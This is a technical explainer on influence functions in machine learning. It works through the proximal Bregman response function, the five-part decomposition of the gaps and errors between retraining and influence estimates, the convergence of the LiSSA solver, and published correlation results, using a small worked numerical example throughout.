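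As λ grows, all the denominators approach λ and the differences in curvature cease to matter. The score itself shrinks to zero, because an ever stronger weight penalty holds the parameters in place. But, as the appendix of *Steering by Influence* notes, λ times the score tends to

−∇L(q, θˢ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θˢ),

the plain dot product of the two gradients with a minus sign. For A and B this limit is −3 and −1. TracIn, an attribution method that Barez and colleagues describe, adds up such dot products over checkpoints saved during training, each multiplied by the learning rate. With θˢ as the only checkpoint, it ranks training examples in the same order as the influence formula with very large damping. "Very large" here means large compared with the greatest curvature in G. At ordinary values of λ, the few steep directions of a deep network still count for much less in the influence score than they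 do in the dot product.

### Cancelling the leftover gradient in the parameters instead

The Bregman divergences are not the only way to make sense of influence at parameters where training has not converged. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, start from the ordinary training loss and require that the gradient left over at θˢ stay the same as ε varies. In the notation used here, their Theorem 1 concerns the solution Θ(ε) of

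∇R(Θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, Θ(ε)) = ∇R(θˢ).

If the losses are smooth enough and H is invertible at θˢ, there is exactly one such solution near θˢ for each small ε. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

dΘ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ),

the classical formula with the full Hessian, now without the requirement that training has converged. The theorem establishes that the point Θ(ε) exists. Schioppa and colleagues point out that retraining need not arrive there.

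Both constructions remove the leftover gradient, so that θˢ solves the equation at ε = 0. They do so in different spaces. Theorem 1 fixes the gradient in the parameters, ∇R(θˢ), which amounts to subtracting the tangent of R in weight space. The PBRF instead fixes the error rᵢ in the outputs of each example and subtracts the tangent of each loss in output space. Without the weight penalty, its condition for a minimum is

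∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ(θ)ᵀ rᵢ.

At θˢ the right-hand side equals ∇R(θˢ), as in Theorem 1. Away from θˢ it changes, because the Jacobian that maps the output errors back to the weights depends on θ. The derivative of the right-hand side is H − G, the residual part of the Hessian. Moving this term to the left-hand side leaves a curvature of H − (H − G) = G. In Theorem 1 the right-hand side is constant, so all of H remains.

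The choice can reverse the sign of the derivative. In the single-weight network, H is −2 and the gradient on each example is −6, so Theorem 1 gives a derivative of −3. An extra copy of an example with target 4 would take θ from 1 to about 0.973, and the output from 1 to about 0.95, away from the target. This happens because the loss curves downward at θˢ, so when the extra copy makes the loss slope more steeply, the only nearby point with the old slope is further from the solution. The PBRF without damping has a derivative of 6/4 = 1.5, which takes the output towards 4. This describes the effect of an extra example more sensibly, and it follows from keeping the tangent in output space, where the loss is convex.

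In this network, adding λI to H corrects the sign only when λ exceeds 2. In real networks, the required λ can be far larger than the regularization used. For the ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularization was on the order of 0.0001. They avoid the unstable inverse by keeping only the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value and holding the parameters fixed in all the others. This removes the nearly flat directions entirely, whereas damping would shrink them gradually, but it keeps strongly negative directions, and the shift along those still has the wrong sign.

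The two derivatives can differ even after training converges. At a minimum of R, the errors on different examples can pull the weights in opposite directions and cancel, so ∇R(θˢ) is zero even though the individual rᵢ are not. The residual part of H weights these errors by the curvature of the outputs, and the weighted errors need not cancel, so H and G can differ.

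## Five differences between retraining and an influence estimate

Bae and colleagues explain the mismatch between retraining and influence estimates by going from one to the other in five steps, changing one thing at a time. They begin with cold-start retraining without the example z. After three steps they reach the PBRF, and after two more they reach the estimate that a program computes. The name of each step refers to the distance between the results before and after it:

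| Result | Objective | Starting point | Distance from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) | Original initialization | |
| Warm-start retraining | R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) | θˢ | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal warm start | R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Q(θ, ε) | θˢ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | ½ δᵀ(G + λI)δ + ε ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀδ | θˢ | Linearization error |
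| Computed estimate | The same quadratic, solved approximately | θˢ | Solver error |

Here ε = −1/N, and δ = θ − θˢ is the shift from the final parameters.

We can follow most of the steps with a one-parameter model. It predicts the same constant θ for each of ten training examples, with loss ½(θ − t)² for a target t. Nine targets are 1 and one is 3, so the average loss is lowest at θ = 1.2. Suppose training stopped early, at θˢ = 1.0, and we want to know the effect of removing the outlier. The damping is λ = 0.1.

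### Warm-start gap

Cold-start and warm-start retraining minimize the same objective from different starting points. In the ten-example model, the starting point makes no difference because there is only one minimum. Without the outlier, all targets are 1, so both runs end at θ = 1.0 and the warm-start gap is zero.

Cold-start and warm-start retraining can give different models when several settings of the weights fit the data equally well. For example, suppose a model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ and is trained from a = b = 0 on two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. Training ends at a = b = 1. If the second example is then removed, retraining from a = b = 0 (a cold start) raises a to 1 again but leaves b at 0. Retraining from a = b = 1 (a warm start) changes neither weight, because the loss on the remaining example is already zero. The cold-start model therefore predicts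 0 for the removed example, while the warm-start model still predicts 1.

The influence formula agrees with the warm start here. The trained model fits the removed example perfectly, so the gradient of the loss on that example is zero, and so is the example's estimated influence. This estimate is correct for the effect of slightly reweighting the example starting from the trained model, but wrong for how the predictions would differ if the model had never seen the example.

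On a quadratic loss like this one, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to its starting point. In a deep network, where it ends also depends on the course of training. Schioppa and colleagues made their own list of five problematic assumptions behind influence functions and found ways around four of them. The remaining assumption is that the final parameters change roughly in proportion to ε. In their experiments, the sensitivity of the parameters to ε grew faster than linearly with the number of training steps, so two runs with slightly different losses could drift far apart. The decomposition by Bae and colleagues doesn't list this drift separately, but includes whatever builds up during a rerun from the original initialization in the warm-start gap.

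*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) questions whether a warm start can replace a cold one for large models and datasets. In its warm-start retraining runs, the loss on a test example settled smoothly for a small network trained on Iris, but less smoothly for one trained on MNIST.

### Proximity gap

The next step adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the objective, because damping the influence formula has the same effect. The penalty keeps the weights near θˢ, so the proximal warm start generally stops short of where an ordinary warm start would end.

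In the ten-example model, the penalty changes nothing because it pulls θ towards θˢ = 1.0, which is also where the loss on the nine remaining examples is lowest. If training had finished at 1.2 before the removal, the penalty would have stopped θ at 1.02 instead of 1.0, leaving a proximity gap of 0.02.

For quadratic losses, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to this penalty. Bae and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the proximal warm start as the result of retraining from θˢ for only a limited number of steps.

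The damping strength λ limits how far the weights can move, so two estimates with different damping approximate different quantities. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA, an iterative method for computing inverse-Hessian-vector products, gave more accurate influence estimates than the conjugate gradient method. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each method.

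### Non-convergence gap

The next step replaces the average training loss R(θ) with the average Bregman divergence from the current outputs, which removes the gradient left over from unfinished training. In the ten-example model, the objectives before and after are

0.9 · ½(θ − 1)² + 0.05(θ − 1)² and
½(θ − 1)² − 0.1 · ½(θ − 3)² + 0.05(θ − 1)².

The 1 in the first term of the second objective is the model's current prediction, not a target. The first objective has its minimum at 1.0 and the second at 0.8, so the non-convergence gap is 0.2.

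Retraining leaves θ at 1.0, so removing the outlier appears to have no effect. Finishing the training would have raised θ from 1.0 to 1.2, but removing the outlier lowers the optimum from 1.2 to 1.0, and the two changes cancel. The PBRF gives a change of −0.2, which matches the shift between the two optima.

The exact match is a coincidence. The outlier's gradient is −2 at θˢ but −1.8 at the optimum, which increases the response by a factor of 10/9, and damping of λ = 0.1 reduces it by the same factor. With λ = 0.001, the PBRF would move by −0.222.

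The name "non-convergence gap" is slightly too narrow because this step also changes the curvature of the response from H + λI to G + λI. H and G can differ even after training converges, so longer training may not close the gap completely.

### Linearization error

The damped influence formula gives the minimum of a quadratic approximation to Q. In the ten-example model, the outputs are already linear in θ and the divergences quadratic, so the approximation changes only the loss on the outlier, replacing it with its tangent.

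In Q, the divergences contribute a curvature of 1, the weight penalty adds 0.1, and the subtracted loss on the outlier removes 0.1. The total is 1.0, so the shift is −0.2/1.0 = −0.2. The approximation replaces the outlier's loss with its tangent, which has no curvature, so the total is 1.1 and the shift is −0.2/1.1 ≈ −0.182. The linearization error is the difference between the two shifts, about 0.018.

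In a deep network, treating the outputs as linear in the weights adds to this error.

### Solver error

With one parameter, the last step is a division. With millions, inverting G + λI directly would take too much memory and time. LiSSA instead starts from a guess for δ and repeats the update

δ ← δ − α[(G + λI)δ + ε ∇L(z, θˢ)],

where α is a step size. Each repetition estimates the product with G from a random batch of training examples, and the program averages several such runs. The update is gradient descent on the quadratic in the table above, so it approaches the exact solution if α is small enough and the batches are large enough. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that LiSSA may fail to converge when the batches are too small.

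In the ten-example model, three repetitions from δ = 0 with α = 0.5 give shifts of −0.100, −0.145 and −0.165. Stopping there leaves a solver error of 0.017. An exact solution with λ = 0.21 would also give −0.165, so stopping early roughly doubles the effective damping. Bae and colleagues mention this implicit damping as a known bias of LiSSA. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that this damping mostly affects low-curvature directions, and that good influence estimates depend on those directions.

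The table gives the value of θ after each step, both for the model that stopped early and for one that finished training:

| Result | Training stopped at 1.0 | Training finished at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Warm-start retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proximal warm start | 1.000 | 1.020 |
| PBRF | 0.800 | 1.020 |
| Linearized PBRF | 0.818 | 1.036 |
| Estimate after three LiSSA steps | 0.835 | 1.051 |

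### Why three are gaps and two are errors

Cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining, the proximal warm start and the PBRF each solve a different problem, so Bae and colleagues call the distances between them "gaps" rather than "errors". They use "error" for the distances introduced by linearization and the solver, which only affect how accurately one solves the PBRF's problem. A survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), loses this distinction when it describes the proximity gap as the error introduced by damping.

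Which of the five differences count as errors depends on what one wants to know. All five are errors for someone who needs to predict the result of retraining. For someone who cares only about infinitesimal reweighting, even the linearization error comes from asking a different question, since the formula gives the exact derivative of the PBRF.

A better solver brings influence estimates closer to the PBRF, but it does not bring the PBRF closer to retraining. *Under the Influence* takes the same view, citing the 2022 results as evidence that the usual fixes for the Hessian shift the estimates' target away from the leave-one-out effect.

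### The measured sizes

Bae and colleagues measured all five parts on models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. They used the same procedure as in their comparison with retraining, with 20 random deletions per setting, and computed every result in the sequence for each deletion. The size of each part is the Euclidean distance between the outputs of two networks, averaged over the training set. These are some of the averages that Bae and colleagues report:

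| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
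| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

(Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text. AlexNet and ResNet-20 are convolutional image classifiers, and the autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input.)

For logistic regression, all five parts are zero to three decimal places, as the theory predicts for a strictly convex loss and a converged model. For ResNet-20, each of the three gaps between retraining and the PBRF is more than a thousand times as large as either error between the PBRF and the computed estimate. The estimate and the PBRF are at most 0.003 apart on average.

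Bae and colleagues say that the errors are at least an order of magnitude smaller than the gaps "for most neural networks". This is accurate, but the transformer, the only language model they tested, fits the pattern least well. Its proximity gap is only about six times its linearization error, and the two errors together allow a distance of up to 8.3 between the estimate and the PBRF. They trained the two-layer model for only 10 epochs because it then began to overfit, which may be why its non-convergence gap is the largest of the five.

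Comparing distances between rows can mislead because the distance grows with the number of outputs. A digit classifier has ten outputs, whereas a language model has one for every word in its vocabulary, usually 10,000 for Penn Treebank. If the transformer had 10,000 outputs, a distance of 57.9 would mean a typical difference of about 0.6 per output, compared with 1.4 for the warm-start gap of ResNet-20. Also, adding the same number to every logit counts towards the distance, even though it leaves a classifier's predicted probabilities unchanged.

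### Solver error with cheaper methods

The small solver errors in the table required long computations. Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 repetitions, averaged five runs, and tuned its scaling so that it converged. Faster methods can be much less accurate. On a convolutional network, Wang and colleagues used a more accurate solver and averaged the scores over several trained models, which gave a rank correlation of 0.6 with retraining. Scores based on EK-FAC, a compact layer-by-layer approximation of G, had a correlation of 0.25.

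Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, call solver error underexplored and break down the related error from approximating the curvature. They trained small perceptrons on 1,617 images of digits and replaced the full Hessian first with G, then with a version of G that ignores interactions between layers, then with EK-FAC, and finally with K-FAC, a cruder form of EK-FAC. After each replacement, they measured how well the influence scores ranked the outcomes of retraining on random halves of the data. This took about 5,000 retraining runs per setting.

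In an eight-layer network trained for 100 epochs, going from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused 58% of the total curvature error. But the size of an error did not determine how much it reduced ranking quality. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G accounted for 3.5% of the curvature error but 72% of the total loss in ranking quality. After 1,000 epochs, it accounted for about 5% of the loss in ranking quality.

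This result fits the five steps, because replacing H with G is part of the move from the proximal warm start to the PBRF and so changes the quantity being estimated. H and G differ most early in training, when the model still makes large errors on its training data, so the replacement makes the estimate less accurate when measured against retraining. Bae and colleagues measured accuracy against the PBRF and found that G was more accurate than H. Using the Hessian instead of G raised the solver error from 0.001 to 0.017 for a perceptron on the Concrete regression dataset, and from 0.007 to 0.009 on Fashion-MNIST.

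### How the parts respond to width, training time and damping

To see what affects each of the five differences, Bae and colleagues varied one property at a time in a perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST. The standard version had two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

| Property | Range | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16 to 8,192 units | Linearization error falls as width grows |
| Depth | 1 to 15 layers | No strong relation with any part |
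| Training time | 100 to 9,000 epochs | Non-convergence gap falls with more training |
| Weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.5 | All five parts fall as it grows |
| Damping λ | 0.000001 to 0.5 | Linearization and solver errors fall, proximity gap grows |
| Share of data removed | 0.1 to 0.9 | Linearization error rises sharply, warm-start gap also rises |

Most of these effects are easy to explain. Wider networks behave more like linear functions of their weights, so a linear approximation is more accurate. Longer training shrinks the gradient left at θˢ. Weight decay makes the loss more like a convex function with a single minimum. Basu and colleagues' results suggested that depth also has an effect, but Bae and colleagues could not confirm this.

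Removing more data means a larger total change in the data weights, which takes the PBRF further from its tangent at ε = 0. It also changes the loss more, so cold-start and warm-start training runs are more likely to end at different parameters.

In the ten-example model, raising the damping λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the linearization error from 0.018 to 0.005, but it also nearly halves the response being estimated, from −0.200 to −0.105. If training had finished at 1.2, the same increase would widen the proximity gap from 0.02 to about 0.105. With very heavy damping, the formula would approximate the PBRF almost perfectly, because both would be close to zero. A small error relative to the PBRF is therefore not by itself a good reason to choose a large λ.

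These tests used one dataset and one type of network. Bae and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each model, which is good practice, but the apparent effects of width or weight decay may partly come from differences in learning rate.

### Limits of the measurements

The sum of the five parts is an upper bound on the distance between retraining and the influence estimate. The actual distance can be smaller because one step can undo another. In the ten-example model that stopped training early, the parts sum to 0.235 if LiSSA stops after three repetitions, but the estimate is only 0.165 from the retrained model because linearization and the solver both move it back towards 1.0.

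The same uncertainty affects the measured networks, because the table of results lists the five parts but not the direct distance from retraining to the estimate. For ResNet-20 the parts sum to 13.4, but the three gaps are similar enough in size that they could almost cancel, so the distance could be anything from zero to 13.4. For AlexNet the warm-start gap is so much larger than the other parts that the distance must lie between 13.27 and 13.54, and nearly all of it comes from the choice of starting point.

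The sizes of the gaps also depend on the order of the steps. If we replaced the training loss before adding the weight penalty in the ten-example model, the minimum would move from 1.0 to 0.778 and then back to 0.8. The non-convergence gap would be 0.222 instead of 0.2, and the proximity gap would be 0.022 instead of 0. In a network that has not converged, the weight penalty limits both the response to the removal and any further training. In Bae and colleagues' order, the proximity gap includes this limit on further training, which has little to do with the removed example.

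A more basic problem is that the distances compare whole networks rather than the effects of a removal. For ResNet-20, the warm-start gap in the table is 4.433 ± 0.059. If the second number is the standard deviation over the 20 deletions, the gap was almost the same whichever image Bae and colleagues removed. Most of it probably comes from something common to all 20 comparisons, such as the different paths of the two runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* points out that random initialization and batching alone can produce different models from the same data. Reusing the initialization and batch order reduces this variation, but the decomposition has no control run with nothing removed.

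Such a control would separate the effect of the example from the effect of more training. In the ten-example model, continuing to train on all the data gives 1.2, and continuing without the outlier gives 1.0. Subtracting the first result from the second gives the correct effect of −0.2. Bae and colleagues tried this subtraction in an appendix, and it brought the retraining results closer to the influence estimates on all four datasets tested. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose the same subtraction and average it over several random training runs, so that chance differences tend to cancel.

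A run of fixed length may also stop before it reaches the minimum of its objective, and the distance to the next result then includes the remaining optimization. Bae and colleagues reduced the learning rate by a factor of ten for the PBRF and its linearized version but do not mention doing so for the proximal warm start, so the non-convergence gap may partly reflect the lower learning rate.

Twenty deletions is also a small sample, particularly when one unusual run can dominate the average. For the perceptron on MNIST, the warm-start gap was 0.208 ± 0.732. Distances cannot be negative, so a spread that large suggests a few deletions account for most of the mean. One run at about 3.3 and nineteen near 0.04 would produce the same figures. Because all 20 deletions in a setting start from the same base network, the spread does not measure how the gaps would change with another initialization.

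The computed estimates still lie very close to the PBRF in most of the networks, since the last two distances directly bound the difference. However, a small distance can still be a large relative error. Removing one example from thousands may barely change the PBRF's outputs, and the table does not include the size of that change. A linearization error of 0.001 is negligible if the outputs move by 0.1 but serious if they move by 0.002. For ResNet-20, both errors are tiny in absolute terms, but the estimated changes in test loss had a correlation of only 0.81 with those of the PBRF.

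## Computing the response directly and comparing estimates with it

The PBRF is the solution of an explicit minimization problem, so an ordinary optimizer can compute it without the influence formula. The difference between this result and an influence estimate combines the linearization and solver errors. Bae and colleagues based their main claim on this comparison, and later authors have used it to test new estimation methods.

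### Minimizing the objective for one example

The computation is a short fine-tuning run:

1. Run θˢ on every training input and store the outputs.
2. Choose an example z and a value of ε, usually −1/N, and set the weights to θˢ.
3. Minimize Q(θ, ε) with a gradient method. At each step, compare the current outputs on a batch of training examples with the stored ones, and add the gradients of ε L(z, θ) and of the weight penalty.
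4. Measure the loss on the query and subtract its value at θˢ.
5. Go back to θˢ and repeat with another example.

The influence formula, with the same ε and λ, estimates each change in the query's loss. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between the computed and estimated changes across the removed examples.

With squared error or cross-entropy, step 3 needs little new code, because the training loss with the stored predictions as soft targets can replace the divergence. Storing the predictions can take a lot of space, about 5 gigabytes for a 1,000-class classifier on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. A language model outputs one number per vocabulary entry at every position in a text, so for language models it is easier to keep a frozen copy of θˢ and run both models on each batch.

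Bae and colleagues describe the PBRF as easier to calculate than leave-one-out retraining. Their PBRF runs took a third as many epochs as retraining from a cold start, but no fewer than retraining from a warm start. Each removed example also needs its own run, so computing the PBRF is practical for checking influence estimates on a few dozen or a few hundred removals, but too slow to replace those estimates.

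### Noise, damping and when to stop

Removing one example has a tiny effect, which the randomness of training can easily hide. With 10,000 training examples, the removal changes the average gradient by one ten-thousandth of that example's gradient. In ordinary retraining with batches of 100, the batch gradient fluctuates by roughly a tenth of a typical example's gradient, about a thousand times as much.

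The proximal Bregman objective avoids most of the noise from sampling batches. At θˢ, the divergence of each training example has zero gradient, so the divergence term adds nothing to the gradient on any batch. Noise appears only once the weights move away from θˢ, and it grows with their distance from it. A simple check of the code is to set ε to zero and confirm that the weights stay exactly at θˢ.

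The check fails if the network gives different outputs for the same input, as it does with dropout (randomly switching off units) or random image cropping. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi and colleagues trained an image classifier with random crops, flips and masked patches, but computed its PBRF on unaltered images. They also froze the running averages that the network uses to normalize its activations.

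The damping in the formula and the weight penalty in Q must use the same λ. Otherwise the two shifts will differ in nearly flat directions, and the correlation may fall even if the solver is perfect.

The size of ε determines which errors the comparison can detect. As ε approaches zero, the PBRF approaches its tangent, and only solver error remains. At ε = −1/N, or when a whole group is removed, the comparison also includes linearization error. A very small ε also requires more numerical precision. Single-precision numbers have only about seven significant digits, so a change of 0.00000001 in a loss near 1 is lost to rounding.

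Deciding when to stop is harder, because a PBRF run that ends early can agree with an influence estimate that also ended early. In the ten-example model that stopped training at 1.0, the exact PBRF shift is −0.200, and three LiSSA steps of size 0.5 gave −0.165. Three gradient steps of the same size on Q give −0.175. The LiSSA estimate differs from the exact response by 0.035 but from the unfinished one by only 0.010.

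Nearly flat directions converge most slowly. If the curvature is far below λ, each gradient step of size α reduces the remaining distance by only a fraction αλ. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, covering half the distance takes about 70,000 steps.

The settings of the 2022 experiments suggest that neither the LiSSA estimates nor the directly computed PBRF fully converged in nearly flat directions. For the perceptrons, Bae and colleagues used λ = 0.001 and ran LiSSA for 5,000 repetitions, with a scaling equivalent to step sizes between 0.002 and 0.1. In a nearly flat direction, this covers between 1% and 39% of the distance to the converged solution. Their PBRF runs on a tenth of MNIST took about 23,500 steps, which would cover 21% at a learning rate of 0.01. The measured agreement therefore probably reflects the steeper directions more than the flattest ones, even though an exact inverse would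 give the flattest directions the most weight.

Choi and colleagues used L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive full-dataset gradients, instead of slow stochastic descent. For logistic regression, they minimized Q until the norm of its gradient fell to about 10⁻¹⁰. Q is convex in this case, with curvature of at least λ = 0.01, so the solution is within about 10⁻⁸ of the true minimum. For their neural networks, where a small gradient doesn't guarantee this, they limited the number of iterations.

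### The 2022 correlations

Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the changes under both kinds of retraining and under the PBRF. The table gives Pearson correlations with the influence estimates, followed by rank correlations in parentheses:

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.22 (0.35) | −0.55 (0.01) |
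| LeNet | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.32 (0.25) | −0.19 (0.12) |
| AlexNet | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.16 (−0.08) |
| VGG13 | 0.98 (0.77) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.45 (−0.07) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.09 (−0.06) |

In every network, the estimates match the PBRF far better than they match the results of either kind of retraining. With 20 deletions per network, most of the retraining correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The correlation of −0.55 for the perceptron deserves little weight, since an appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison.

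Among the retraining results, only AlexNet's warm start agrees moderately with the estimates on both measures. AlexNet also had the smallest proximity and non-convergence gaps on MNIST, so its warm-start retraining ended unusually close to the PBRF.

The rank correlations matter more for attribution, because people mostly use influence scores to pick out the most influential examples. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF is 0.93, but the rank correlation is only 0.52. This can happen when the estimates track the PBRF closely for a few deletions with large effects but rank the rest poorly. The rank correlations are also imprecise, because they come from only 20 deletions. LeNet's 0.52 is compatible with true values from about 0.10 to 0.78, and ResNet-20's 0.81 with values from about 0.57 to 0.92.

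Bae and colleagues repeated the comparison with the full Hessian on perceptrons for four datasets, because earlier critics had not used the Gauss-Newton matrix. These are the Pearson correlations (Concrete and Energy are regression datasets):

| Dataset | PBRF, estimates with G | PBRF, estimates with H | Warm start, estimates with H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Energy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
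| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

The estimates agree with the PBRF whether they use G or H. On the two regression datasets, estimates using G match the PBRF slightly better, while estimates using H match warm-start retraining better (the correlation with retraining was 0.09 on both datasets when using G). The theory predicts this pattern, because G is the curvature of the PBRF at θˢ and H is the curvature of the training loss. But 20 deletions are too few to establish differences of this size.

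### Subtracting the effect of extra training

The PBRF removes the effect of further training by changing the objective. The alternative, which Bae and colleagues call two-stage retraining, removes it by subtraction. They took the difference between the final weights of the continued runs with and without z and added it to θˢ.

These are the Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and the changes in test loss:

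| Dataset | Warm start | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The warm-start and PBRF columns match those for the full-Hessian estimates, so the two-stage figures presumably refer to those estimates too. The rank correlations for two-stage retraining were lower on three of the datasets, at 0.75 for Energy, 0.53 for MNIST and 0.52 for Fashion-MNIST.

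Why the subtraction helps depends on whether every deletion is measured on the same test example. If it is, the extra training adds the same constant to each change in loss, which does not affect the correlation. The subtraction could then help only by bringing the model back near θˢ, where the query has the gradient that the influence formula uses. If the test example varies between deletions, the extra training adds a different amount each time, and subtracting it removes a source of scatter. Bae and colleagues mention only randomly selected test examples, which fits either design.

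Two-stage retraining still includes differences that the PBRF excludes, because it has no weight penalty to limit how far the weights move and the random variation between its two runs does not cancel completely. It needs one more run than warm-start retraining, but the run on all the data can be reused for every removal if the batch order stays the same.

### Testing other approximations against the PBRF

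*Approximating the output penalty.* Each PBRF run has to pass through the training data repeatedly to compute the divergences. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces BGLN-D, a method that aims to avoid this by summarizing the data. It treats each ReLU unit as a random switch that is on as often as the unit was active during the last epoch of training. The average change in the outputs then depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs. Unlike the influence formula, BGLN-D does not treat the outputs as linear in the weights, so it keeps the interactions between weights in different layers.

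For each of five regression datasets, they trained a perceptron, removed 50 examples one at a time and computed the PBRF with stochastic gradient descent. They then compared the change in the loss on the removed example itself, known as its self-influence, with three approximations. One was BGLN-D and another was the usual linearized estimate, solved with the conjugate gradient method. The third, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), treats every weight as independent of the others. The table gives Pearson correlations with the PBRF, and rank correlations in parentheses:

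| Dataset | BGLN-D | Conjugate gradient | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.96 (0.97) | 0.92 (0.94) | 0.78 (0.57) |
| Energy | 0.99 (0.98) | 0.97 (0.98) | 0.68 (0.39) |
| Housing | 0.95 (0.83) | 0.92 (0.89) | 0.86 (0.33) |
| Kinetics | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.88 (0.86) | 0.36 (0.30) |
| Wine | 0.99 (0.90) | 0.99 (0.94) | 0.97 (0.70) |

Dhawan and colleagues conclude that BGLN-D correlates with the PBRF more strongly than the other two methods. This holds for the Pearson correlations, apart from a tie on Wine, but BGLN-D ranks the examples less accurately than the conjugate gradient method on Housing and Wine. Self-influence is also easier to estimate than the effect on a separate query's loss, because removing an example nearly always raises the loss on that example, and raises it more when the example's gradient is large. On Wine, even EWC reaches a Pearson correlation of 0.97.

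Klochkov and Liu, in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, used the PBRF to check whether LiSSA converges with the settings they recommend. They used two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (25 million). For each of 25 random training images, they compared LiSSA's estimates with the PBRF on 500 test images. The 2022 design instead compared removed examples with one another. Klochkov and Liu's comparison shows which test images a given training image affects most, whereas attribution identifies the training images that most affect a given query.

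They set ε to 10⁻⁸, about one eightieth of the weight of a single ImageNet image, and optimized in double precision. They also gave the PBRF the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as LiSSA. As in the ten-example model, matching the number of steps hides some of the error from stopping early. The hidden error should be modest here, because their settings cover 87% to 90% of the distance even in flat directions.

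The training images fell into three groups. In the first, the two sets of values were approximately equal. In the second, both were too small to distinguish from zero. In the third, both were large but did not match. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in the third group the optimization moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with such a small ε. Klochkov and Liu calculated their recommended settings for λ = 5. With that damping, the influence formula can move the weights by at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the length of the example's gradient, so the gradient would have to be enormous for the model to leave the region where the approximation works. The random batches may instead have made both computations unstable. The paper proves that LiSSA can diverge when batches are too small, and one of its ResNet-50 runs ended in a numerical overflow,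 which Klochkov and Liu attribute to a large gradient.

Because λ is large, the matching cases also provide only limited evidence about ordinary damping. The measured curvatures of ResNet-18 add up to about 14,500, so at most about 2,900 of its 11 million directions can have a curvature above 5. Damping dominates in nearly all the others, and the estimate is close to a plain dot product of gradients.

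In October 2026, Choi and colleagues used the PBRF to measure how well influence estimates predict the effect of removing many examples at once. They tested logistic regression on Dogfish (1,800 dog and fish images), a perceptron on MNIST, and ResNet9 (a small convolutional network) on CIFAR-10. In each setting, they removed 100 random groups, one at a time, and compared the estimated and computed changes in loss on 100 test examples.

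The standard estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates, and it already ranked the groups well. The median rank correlation was 0.984 on Dogfish with 30% of the data removed, 0.997 on MNIST with 10% removed, and 0.986 for ResNet9 with 1% removed.

Correct ranking does not imply correct size. If every estimate were half the true change, both correlations would still be 1. Choi and colleagues therefore also report

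R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true changes from their mean),

without rescaling the estimates first. For true changes that average zero, estimates of half the right size would give an R² of 0.75.

Their correction takes account of the curvature that disappears when the group's own losses do. They split the group into two clusters with similar gradients, calculate the usual parameter shift for each, and choose two coefficients for combining the shifts. With a single coefficient, the correction can only stretch or shrink the original shift. A full correction, which is more expensive, solves for every parameter. These are the median values of R²:

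| Setting | Standard estimate | One coefficient | Two coefficients | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish, 30% removed | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| MNIST, 10% removed | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet9, 1% removed | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | not reported |
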